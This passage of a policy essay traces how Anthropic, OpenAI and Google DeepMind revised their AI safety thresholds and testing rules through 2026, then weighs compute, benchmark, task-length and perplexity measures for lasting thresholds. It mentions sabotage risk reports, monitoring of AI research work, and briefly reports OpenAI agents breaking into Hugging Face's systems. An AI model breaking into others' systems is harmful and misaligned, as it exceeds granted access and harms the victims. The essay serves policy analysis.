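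The proposal includes close oversight because of its assumption about developers' incentives. If companies interpret a principle for themselves and nobody checks, their discretion could easily do more harm than an outdated rule would. Anthropic's current policy follows only half of the advice, since it relies heavily on general wording but lets the company interpret it.

It is less certain that rules will become feasible over time. Researchers will learn more about testing AI models, but this makes rules more attractive only if the knowledge stays valid for longer than it takes to write and approve them. If the models change as fast as the tests improve, a thoroughly validated protocol may suit the previous generation of models. In that case, a government that waits five years before writing its rules will be no better off unless it has also found a faster way to revise them.

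## How thresholds and test methods have fared in AI developers' policies

AI developers have been writing and revising rules on a fast-changing subject since 2023, so there is now some evidence of how quickly different kinds of rule go out of date. The best record is the changelog at the end of Anthropic's RSP, which lists the changes in each version and usually explains why the company made them.

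### Eight revisions in under three years

Anthropic put the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September 2023 and version 3.4, the eighth revision, on 8 July 2026. It revised the policy about 2.9 times a year over that period, more than twice the average amendment rate of American state constitutions. Version 3.4 still seems to have been current on 12 November 2026, when Zinner (*Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026) found nothing newer on Anthropic's policy page than the August Risk Report.

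The revisions came in bursts. The first version lasted almost thirteen months, and three more followed between October 2024 and May 2025. Anthropic published version 3.0 nine months later, in February 2026. The company calls it a "comprehensive rewrite", so it counts as a replacement rather than an amendment. Anthropic then amended the new text four times in nineteen weeks. Brown argues that young state constitutions cause trouble because they contain drafting errors. That explanation fits here too, since at least two of the four amendments fixed wording that people had found unclear.

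These figures measure how often Anthropic wanted to change its policy. They can't show how the policy would hold up if it were entrenched, because managers who want a change need only persuade the board. Amending a constitution 2.9 times a year despite a supermajority rule and a referendum would take enormous pressure. If the RSP had been entrenched in 2023, the pressure Anthropic faced to change it would have produced fewer revisions, and more outdated clauses or strained readings of them.

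Counting versions also gives every revision equal weight, even though version 2.0 made eleven changes that have their own headings in Anthropic's changelog and version 2.2 amended a footnote. The table below therefore tracks individual provisions instead. Several entries refer to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), Anthropic's name for sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. Effective compute combines the computing power used for training and improvements in algorithms into one measure.

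| Layer | Provision | How long it lasted | What Anthropic put in its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation method | Evaluations specified in advance | 13 months | A case that the model is far enough from the threshold |
| Evaluation method | 1% of compute for elicitation; a sixfold safety buffer | 13 months | Matching the efforts of likely adversaries; informal forecasts |
| Evaluation method | Full testing every three months | 13 months | Testing after six months of improvements or a fourfold rise in effective compute, which lasted 16 months |
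| Capability threshold | Autonomous replication | 13 months | A checkpoint that prompts further tests |
| Capability threshold | AI research, single threshold | 5½ months | Two thresholds |
| Capability threshold | AI research, two thresholds | 11 months | A doubling of the pace of AI progress, reworded after 5 weeks and again after 14 |
| Capability threshold | Help for state weapons programmes | 11 months | Novel chemical and biological weapons, reworded after 3 months |
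| Capability threshold | Help for people with basic technical training to make weapons | Still in force | Narrower since February 2026 |
| Required safeguards | Detailed controls for ASL-3 | 13 months | Standards that describe the result |
| Required safeguards | Pledge not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards | 29 months | Promises that depend on competitors |
| Procedure | Responsible Scaling Officer; board approval of changes | Still in force | Further duties for the officer |
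| Procedure | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | 16 months | Risk Reports |

The lifetimes are approximate. Anthropic dropped or loosened several testing rules on the same day in October 2024, when it first revised the document, thirteen months after publishing it. These rules therefore don't provide independent evidence that such rules last thirteen months, and some had stopped working before the revision.

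### Why the testing rules went first

The first RSP specified which evaluations Anthropic's testers should run, how often, and with how much computing power. It also included a sixfold buffer, intended to keep models that passed the tests safely below the threshold. In version 2.0, Anthropic explained that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or raise an alarm too early. Its best tests also changed so often that getting board approval beforehand had become impractical.

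When it published version 2.0, Anthropic also listed where it had broken the letter of the old policy during the first year:

- It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy specified for testing autonomy, although one reading of the policy required a policy update first.
- It left some basic elicitation techniques out of some evaluations, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
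- In one field it ran tests that nobody had designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that none of these lapses posed more than a minimal risk, which is believable for the three-day delay. Because a deadline is easy to check, the company had to admit a trivial breach. It responded by doubling the interval between evaluations to six months, arguing that the shorter interval had made teams run evaluations frequently instead of improving them. The case seems to fit Karnofsky's worry about staff who satisfy a rule's literal terms and lose sight of its purpose.

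More fundamentally, the buffer failed because testers needed to predict how much more capable a model would become with six times the effective compute, and Anthropic concluded that the science of evaluation couldn't support confident predictions of this kind. Nobody knew how to measure the safety margin the number seemed to provide, whereas inspectors could at least carry out the test for Oklahoma's 115-degree threshold.

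The missing elicitation techniques are more worrying than the missed deadline. If testers don't draw out what a model can do, a dangerous model may appear harmless, and a flexible rule does nothing to prevent this. The new wording requires Anthropic to match the efforts it expects from adversaries. This is a better aim than spending 1% of compute, but outsiders would find it much harder to notice a failure.

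The replacements didn't last either. Anthropic kept the fourfold and six-month triggers in version 2.2, along with a checkpoint for models that could carry out a wide range of software tasks taking two to eight hours. Models that fell short of it needed no further testing for the research thresholds. Version 3.4 has neither the triggers nor the checkpoint.

### The threshold for automated AI research

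Some thresholds proved as unstable as the tests. One was for autonomous replication, roughly an AI system's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic had chosen it as a provisional trigger for ASL-3 safeguards while it worked out which dangers mattered. In October 2024, it decided that the abilities it had first described wouldn't justify those safeguards, and it reduced the threshold to a checkpoint.

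In the same version, Anthropic added a threshold for AI systems that could significantly advance AI development. Five and a half months later, it split this threshold in two. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. It would reach the upper one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate effective scaling.

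The lower threshold, AI R&D-4, compares a model with junior research staff, whose work a research company presumably understands. Even so, when Anthropic announced on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, the company admitted that it was getting harder to be confident about this and that the assessment had become more subjective than it would have liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed the threshold.

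Crossing AI R&D-4 would have added fairly little to Anthropic's obligations, although the timing makes it look as if the company removed the threshold just before its models reached it. The threshold required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had already introduced, and a written case explaining how it had dealt with the risk that models might pursue misaligned goals. The company had also promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on the day of the announcement.

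The expensive requirement, at AI R&D-5, was for at least ASL-4 security, able to stop state-level attackers from stealing model weights. Anthropic's rewritten policy kept a similar threshold but moved this level of security into its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic declines to promise to follow alone. The company's own plan for the new threshold includes ambitious security research, but doesn't guarantee that the research will achieve that level of security.

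Version 3.0 set the new threshold at the point where AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic chose the first meaning. A footnote in version 3.4 shows how demanding that is, using an example in which developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms over a given period, for a ninefold gain. To double the rate of progress, they would need something like an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in the same period. Doubling researchers' productivity might produce much less than that.

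In July Anthropic also decided that help from AI doesn't count if it only offsets a slowdown from other causes. On both questions it chose the meaning that makes the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic describes the April changes as mostly clarifications but acknowledges in the changelog that its change to this threshold was partly substantive. In the July entry, it concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

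### The weapons threshold that kept its wording

Anthropic's basic threshold for weapons has changed much less. In version 2.2 of its policy, a model crossed the threshold by significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them. Version 3.4 describes the people and the help in almost the same words, though Anthropic rewrote the rest of the policy in between.

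The threshold now covers only chemical and biological weapons, and only those "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". A model that helped an amateur build a radiological device would have met the old wording but not the new one. The threshold still covers the same kind of help to the same kind of person for the biological weapons that worry Anthropic most.

The basic weapons threshold has probably lasted because it describes a danger and leaves out how to test for it, so a better method of drawing out a model's knowledge of biology wouldn't make the wording wrong. The threshold for AI research depends on quantities that Anthropic had to define as it went along, such as the normal rate of progress and the share of a speed-up that comes from AI. The harder weapons threshold, originally about help for state programmes, fared worse than the basic one. It now concerns AI that can replace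 one of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a novel weapon, and Anthropic reworded it again after three months because the earlier version didn't track the danger closely enough.

The basic threshold was not easy to apply, even though its wording stayed steady. In the post explaining version 3.0, Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity". Its models did well enough on quick biology tests that the company could no longer argue confidently that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high. Longer trials with people were inconclusive. A threshold can therefore still describe the right danger when the available tests no longer show clearly whether a model has reached it.

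Anthropic also has no threshold for cyberattacks. In version 2.2 of its policy, it listed cyber operations as an area to investigate and intended to decide on thresholds and safeguards in a later version, but none of the four thresholds in version 3.4 covers hacking. Keeping the wording of the weapons clause stable does not protect against a danger missing from the list.

### From lists of controls to arguments for safety

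In October 2024 Anthropic stopped listing detailed controls for ASL-3 and instead described the result they had to achieve. For example, the security standard in version 2.2 of the RSP required a model to be highly protected against non-state attackers trying to steal its weights. Anthropic moved the detail to its website, where it published plans for four layers of filtering and monitoring and seventeen kinds of security measure, including fake model weights to bait intruders. It called these descriptions "non-binding", so it could change its methods without revising the RSP, but it could also drop one without breaking a promise.

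A security requirement can sensibly describe the result, because the methods that keep thieves out change all the time, but someone then has to decide whether the result has been achieved. Under version 2.2, Anthropic made that decision in a formal safeguards assessment before it could deploy a model above a threshold.

Anthropic never specified the safeguards for the next level, ASL-4, and in version 2.2 it still promised more information "in a future update". In an earlier revision, it had already dropped the commitment to have tests for each new level defined by the time it had models at the level below. In the rewrite, it stopped listing specific controls in advance for future models. Anthropic explains in an appendix that such lists had proved "overly rigid", and that it now prefers to specify what kind of argument a developer should make about the risk. For its existing ASL-3 protections,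 it still promises to maintain or improve particular measures.

The difference makes sense because Anthropic could write a minimum standard for its filters after it had built them and seen how they worked, but it had no comparable experience of defending a model against a determined government. However, how strict it is to require an argument for safety depends on who has to accept the argument. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and it thinks third parties should eventually judge the arguments. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer do so in most cases.

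### The procedures that date from 2023

The oldest surviving parts of the policy are procedures. The first RSP created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer and required the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Both arrangements survived the rewrite, and neither depends on how capable the models are or which tests researchers trust.

Other procedures have changed a good deal, though often toward more scrutiny. In October 2024 Anthropic introduced internal critique and outside expert advice on its assessments. In April 2026 it gave the Trust the right to request external reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. The July revision required Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted a public Risk Report, but it also reduced the group of employees entitled to the fully unredacted report from all staff with regular security clearance to at least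 200 people. Anthropic said that some information was too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company.

A rule may last because it is easy to follow. A company can keep an officer and a changelog for decades without delaying a product, so the age of these procedures doesn't show that they would withstand pressure. The pledge to pause was the part of the policy most likely to cost Anthropic a great deal of money, and it lasted less than two and a half years.

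### Why Anthropic gave up the pledge to pause

Until February 2026 the RSP committed Anthropic not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic says it abandoned this promise because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others went ahead without them, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. The developer that paused would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

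The remaining promise depends on the position of other companies. If Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop waiting if it loses its lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and will delay until it can. If a single competitor adopts a better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up but may continue development in the meantime.

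These promises follow from Anthropic's argument, but they are hard to trigger because they require clear evidence about rivals' secret projects. Anthropic admits that it will often have too little information to tell which case applies. The promises also don't cover what seems the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published on the day of the rewrite, Karnofsky expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "hard commitments". He points out that the company could always revise the RSP, and that earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. On his account, Anthropic did something the policy had allowed from the beginning. This rebuts the charge of bad faith, but it also confirms Mowshowitz's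 complaint that the policy ultimately rests on trust in the company. Karnofsky grants that it had been easy to get the impression that the RSP bound Anthropic irrevocably.

The strongest practical reason for the change is the pressure he describes to find that models had not crossed the highest thresholds. Anthropic itself had to judge whether its promise to stop applied, with ambiguous evidence and a great deal of money at stake. Removing the promise made it easier for Anthropic to admit that a model was dangerous. Anthropic could instead have kept the promise and let somebody else make the judgement, which would have relieved the same pressure but cost the company much more.

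GovAI thinks that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow in practice, but it fears that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding enough to compensate. The first view assumes that Anthropic would have broken its pledge. That may well be right, but it can't be checked, because the company withdrew the pledge before anything obliged it to pause.

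### Which changes technology forced

A changelog doesn't show why a developer changed its policy, but even an independent regulator that gained nothing from less demanding rules would have had to change the fixed share of compute, the prespecified tests and the sixfold buffer. New research made the tests obsolete, and the buffer required predictions that nobody could make. Such a regulator would probably also have clarified the ambiguous definition of a doubling in AI progress, although it might have chosen the stricter meaning.

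The demotion of autonomous replication is harder to judge. Anthropic had learned more about the danger and concluded that it had set the threshold too low. OpenAI moved the same ability out of its main categories in 2025. Their agreement is some evidence that the original threshold was wrong, but both companies had an interest in removing a threshold that their models were approaching.

The narrowing of the ASL-3 security standard in May 2025 looks more like a way to avoid cost. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard eight days before announcing that its newest model would be the first to fall under it. It explained that jailbreaks were a likelier route to misuse than theft by employees, and cited no technical discovery. The comparison is fair, but a stolen model can be copied and passed on without filters, so a single theft could also reach many users. An independent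 regulator might have accepted Anthropic's argument, but it would surely have asked why the company made it that week.

The stated reason for dropping the pledge to pause was competition. Changes in technology had not made the pledge's wording obsolete, since "acceptable levels" of risk meant as much in 2026 as in 2023. A treaty or law binding all developers would have solved the competition problem with the wording unchanged. The ambiguity of the tests also made the pledge harder to apply, though a company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous could respond by stopping more readily.

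If such a policy were entrenched, some of these changes should be quick to make and others slow. Delay would have kept Anthropic using bad tests for longer, perhaps with serious consequences, but it would also have given outsiders time to object to the insider exemption and the loss of the pledge. Under the present procedure, the board can approve a new buffer and drop a central promise at the same meeting and by the same vote.

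### ASL-3 and the value of a cautious default

The basic weapons threshold did work in May 2025. Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time, and couldn't determine whether it had crossed the threshold. Version 2.2 required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. On 22 May Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which it had not used for any earlier model. In its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company explained that it had clearly ruled out the risk for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4.

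The safeguards included Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for help with weapons, and stronger security for the model's weights. They cost money, and the classifiers sometimes blocked harmless questions from biologists. Anthropic had to have the safeguards ready before release, and the RSP gave its staff a known standard to work towards. The company counts this as a success of the old policy, which it says acted as a "forcing function" by making people do difficult preparation in time.

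With a vague threshold and an uncertain test, people could have argued endlessly about Opus 4, but the policy's default determined in advance which way to decide if the argument couldn't be resolved. A drafter can write such a default without knowing anything about future tests, so it would apply to a biology exam in 2025 and to a completely different method in 2030.

The default is weaker in version 3.4. Anthropic now treats the threshold for automated research as met "if we determine" that one of its two conditions holds, so doubt no longer has the same automatic effect. Anthropic still recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument for safety, which puts the burden of proof on them, but this recommendation is in the part of the policy that Anthropic can't promise to follow unilaterally.

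### OpenAI's Critical threshold for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. It graded models from Low to Critical in each category of risk, and OpenAI could continue developing a model only if the risk after safeguards was High or lower. OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025, and the new version concentrates on two levels. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability needs them during development too.

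OpenAI's 2025 rewrite resembles Anthropic's changes in several ways. OpenAI moved autonomous replication and nuclear and radiological risks to a list of subjects for further research, and stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's policy already contained a similar warning, but Anthropic didn't drop its own pledge until ten months later.

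OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds affected how it handled two models in 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* records that the company treated that model as being at the High level in February, as a precaution. On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company paused internal work with the model wherever that work didn't meet stricter controls. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level. It began a limited release two days later and restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

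OpenAI made this decision while its framework was about to change. In July its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and on 18 August Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI was planning new rules. OpenAI applied the definition of Critical it had published in 2025 rather than waiting for a more convenient one, accepted the restrictions and said so publicly.

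The case is encouraging, but the threshold wasn't the only thing pushing OpenAI towards caution. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI would have had trouble persuading anyone that its next model posed no serious danger online. The Critical label also didn't prevent a release. OpenAI itself judged that its safeguards were sufficient, and the first customers got access only two days after the designation. The threshold had its clearest effect in August, when OpenAI stopped some internal work because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold, much as Anthropic had acted on uncertainty about Claude Opus 4.

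Google DeepMind has revised its Frontier Safety Framework less often. It published the first version in May 2024 and new versions in February and September 2025. Its thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. The first version aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Anthropic soon dropped similar numbers from its own policy. In February 2025 Google DeepMind added that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In September it introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. The companies mostly agree that biological weapons and cyberattacks are concerns, but they evidently disagree about whether to include persuasion.

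### Anthropic reaches the research threshold

The wording that Anthropic adopted in July 2026 received its first real test within months. The threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over an extended period without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

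In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then examined the unredacted report and other internal data. According to Zinner, METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not.

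The difference between 1.97 and 2 would matter for a threshold set at a doubling, but nobody can measure the pace that precisely. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's broader investigation put the current pace at about twice the earlier one, with a range from roughly 1.3 to 3. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, concluded from the same evidence that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Anthropic had clarified what it meant by a doubling over two revisions, but informed people still disagreed about whether one had happened.

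Outsiders can check only part of the calculation. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to verify, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies speed up. Because that is a real drawback, a threshold of this kind needs a judge with access to confidential data.

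On 10 November Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, as the policy allows. The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it didn't think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was only about that model. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom.

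Anthropic deserves credit for acting on a forecast. If it had waited for published results to prove the doubling, the research behind them would already have been months old. In an earlier filing, the company had admitted that it noticed a previous acceleration only afterwards. A threshold based only on observed results would have made it more likely to repeat that mistake.

The consequences of meeting the threshold are milder under version 3.4 than under the old policy. Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development activity, use AI to search the records for signs of trouble, assess its models' alignment systematically, and report on progress. It must also obtain an external review of any Risk Report on such a model if the public version leaves out important information. It doesn't have to stop unless one of the cases involving competitors applies. In the filing, it said only that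 it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

In the same month, Anthropic postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the company's recent precautions as voluntary steps towards the legislation Amodei proposes, which would include speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but now believes developers need to slow down. Mathur reports that Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay when only a few months separate the leading American companies. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause because a careful developer might fall behind. By November it was willing to accept some of that risk, provided it chose when to pause and for how long.

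## Which measurements could support a lasting AI threshold

METR and Anthropic could disagree about whether AI progress had doubled partly because the pace of progress has no agreed unit. Legislators have mostly preferred thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model, which a company can count.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out while training a model. It is usually given in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are sums and products of decimal numbers. For an ordinary language model, engineers can estimate it before training starts:

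operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). Training it took roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

Llama 3.1 therefore exceeds the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, although it can try to rebut the presumption. In the United States, President Biden set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, in a 2023 executive order. President Trump revoked the order in 2025, but California and New York have since put the same figure into their laws on frontier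 AI.

Anthropic went back to the lower figure when it proposed a federal law in June 2026. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) recommends covering developers whose models need more than 10^25 operations and who also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

Compute is relatively easy to check. A developer can calculate the total for a training run in advance from the number of chips and how long they will run, so a law can apply before a dangerous model exists. Outsiders need access to the developer's records to check that total. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every workload and let auditors check the logs, to verify how much compute goes into making models more capable. This is harder than adding up one training run because somebody has to classify each workload by its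 purpose. They think a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

#### How fast the line drifts

An error of 6% hardly matters beside the change in what 10^25 operations can buy. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a capability that once needed 10^25 operations needs, after *t* years,

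10^25 / *g*^*t*

If efficiency improves threefold each year, the compute required falls by a factor of 27 in three years, to about 3.7 × 10^23 operations. Three years have just passed since European negotiators agreed on their threshold in December 2023. The duties attached to it only began to apply in August 2025, when the compute required would already have fallen about sixfold at that rate.

The figure of three is an approximation. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, though anything from five to fourteen months is plausible. A threshold would last much longer if the true figure were fourteen months than if it were five.

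| Time for the required compute to halve | Gain per year | Operations needed after three years | Time until the line is off by a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.9 years |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 4.4 × 10^23 | 2.2 years |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 6.8 × 10^22 | 1.4 years |

Later papers have revised the estimate both up and down. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also from Epoch AI, compares models on a common scale of ability and finds somewhat faster gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) finds that much of the historical gain came from methods that help mainly large models, and that small models have improved far more slowly than people assumed. If that is right, models trained with little compute will gain dangerous abilities later than the formula predicts. Legislators can't tell today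 whether a threshold set at 10^25 will be off by a factor of six or 150 after three years.

As training budgets grow, a fixed compute threshold also comes to cover more models. A critic quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile piece on a conservative blog, complains that leading models now take about 10^27 operations to train, a hundred times the figure in Anthropic's proposal. Developers rarely publish these totals, so the estimate is rough, but training compute has risen. Epoch AI put GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, at around 2 × 10^25 operations.

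Whether 10^25 is now too high or too low depends on the law's purpose. If the law is meant to burden only the few companies at the frontier, the figure should rise as budgets grow. If it is meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability, the figure should fall as training becomes more efficient. A single figure that suited both purposes tolerably well in 2023 therefore can't suit both for long.

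#### Ability that training compute misses

Models now gain many of their abilities after pre-training, the long first stage in which they learn to predict text. Developers follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. California's law counts the operations used in this later training, but not the compute that customers use to run the finished model. Yet a model that works on a problem for hours, with software tools and the chance to check its results, can do things that it can't do in one quick answer. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that a law that targets models by their training compute "may quickly become out of date" for reasons like these.

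Anthropic concedes in its proposal that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense. It would have the criteria reviewed at least once a year, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A developer can't cross a compute threshold by accident and has little room to dispute having crossed it. Compute is therefore a good measure for deciding who must undergo closer review, though it gives very little indication of what that review will find.

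### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It measures ability directly, but benchmarks become outdated as models improve. Epoch AI's FrontierMath collects research-level mathematics problems, and its hardest tier, Tier 4, consisted of 50 problems meant to take specialists a long time. When Epoch published the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish strong models from one another.

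The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch replaced the original set with a corrected one of 43 problems, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. An entrenched threshold would have kept the errors. If a law had set its threshold at 60% on a test whose answer key was wrong for 42% of the problems, a model that solved every problem could have scored no more than 58%, and the law would never have applied. Not every error in FrontierMath was of this kind, but when the test came out, nobody knew how many errors it had.

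Thresholds based on human performance may be less durable than they look, because a model can outscore experts on a test without being able to replace them. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that Rein and colleagues published in November 2023, people with or studying for doctorates in the relevant field got 65% right, and GPT-4 got 39%. Ten months later, OpenAI announced that its o1 model had outscored experts with doctorates on the hardest subset, but added that this did not make o1 more capable than such a person in all respects. A law that set its threshold at "expert level in science" and used GPQA as the test would have wrongly classed o1 as a substitute for a scientist.

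A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem*, explains why benchmark scores are hard to interpret. A typical benchmark is a set of assorted tasks, and the score is the fraction completed. Scores can rank models loosely or track a milestone, such as whether any model can yet do a certain thing, but they don't measure how large a step in ability lies between 40% and 60%. A threshold needs only a milestone, but whoever sets it has to know which score corresponds to the danger, and usually learns this only after a model has reached that score.

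A score is easy to check, since anyone with the questions and access to the model can rerun the test. But public questions end up in training data, so models may reproduce memorized answers. Keeping the questions secret means outsiders have to trust whoever holds them. OpenAI, for example, paid for FrontierMath and had access to a large share of the problems, though Epoch held some back.

### Task length

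METR's time horizon measures AI ability in a unit that people understand, the time a task takes a skilled person. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has a model attempt each task several times and fits a curve to show how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-4's was about three and a half minutes. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5.

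A time horizon measured in hours has no maximum, unlike a percentage score, but the tasks used to estimate it can become too easy. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added to its chart in May 2026, METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours, and it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When a model completes nearly every task, there are too few failures to show the limit of its ability.

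Some thresholds can still be measured despite the ceiling. If a policy called for action at eight hours, a result of "at least 16 hours" would show that a model had crossed the threshold. A threshold of a month's work would need new tasks, and timing people on month-long tasks takes months and is expensive. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both put the recent doubling time at about four months. At that rate, models would go from 16 hours to a working month of about 167 hours in a little over a year. METR would have to build and time the longer tasks in less time than that to keep its measurements usable.

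The number can also change while the model stays the same. METR first measured GPT-5 at 137 minutes in August 2025. With the enlarged task suite of January 2026, the measurement rose 56%, and in March METR fixed a modelling problem that had inflated recent values by up to a fifth. The number also depends on the required success rate, since a model's 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, reproduces an 80% version of METR's chart, which he calls the one people share most when they argue that AI has begun to improve itself. A law that set a threshold of "two hours" would have to specify the success rate, the task suite and the method of fitting the curve, and all three would then be fixed in the law.

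Task length is still a useful measure. METR's corrections improved it, and few other measures can be used to compare GPT-4 with a model released three years later. But the comparison depends on an organisation continuing to revise the test, and entrenching the test would prevent those revisions.

### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that would avoid task suites. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in an essay of 22 November that developers should track perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Given the start of a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The test looks at the probability *p* it gave to the token that actually came:

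log-perplexity = average of −ln *p*

If a model gives 90% probability to one correct token and 10% to the next, its log-perplexity over the two is about 1.2. A model that gave every correct token 100% would score zero, but no model can do this on real text because some of it is unpredictable.

The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for recent models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) gives 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms counted per token, the typical probability that the models gave to the right token rose from 37% to at least 45%. This small rise spans the progress from the first ChatGPT to systems that find security flaws and prove theorems. If two ways of running the test gave scores 0.02 apart, the difference would be about a tenth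 of the whole improvement.

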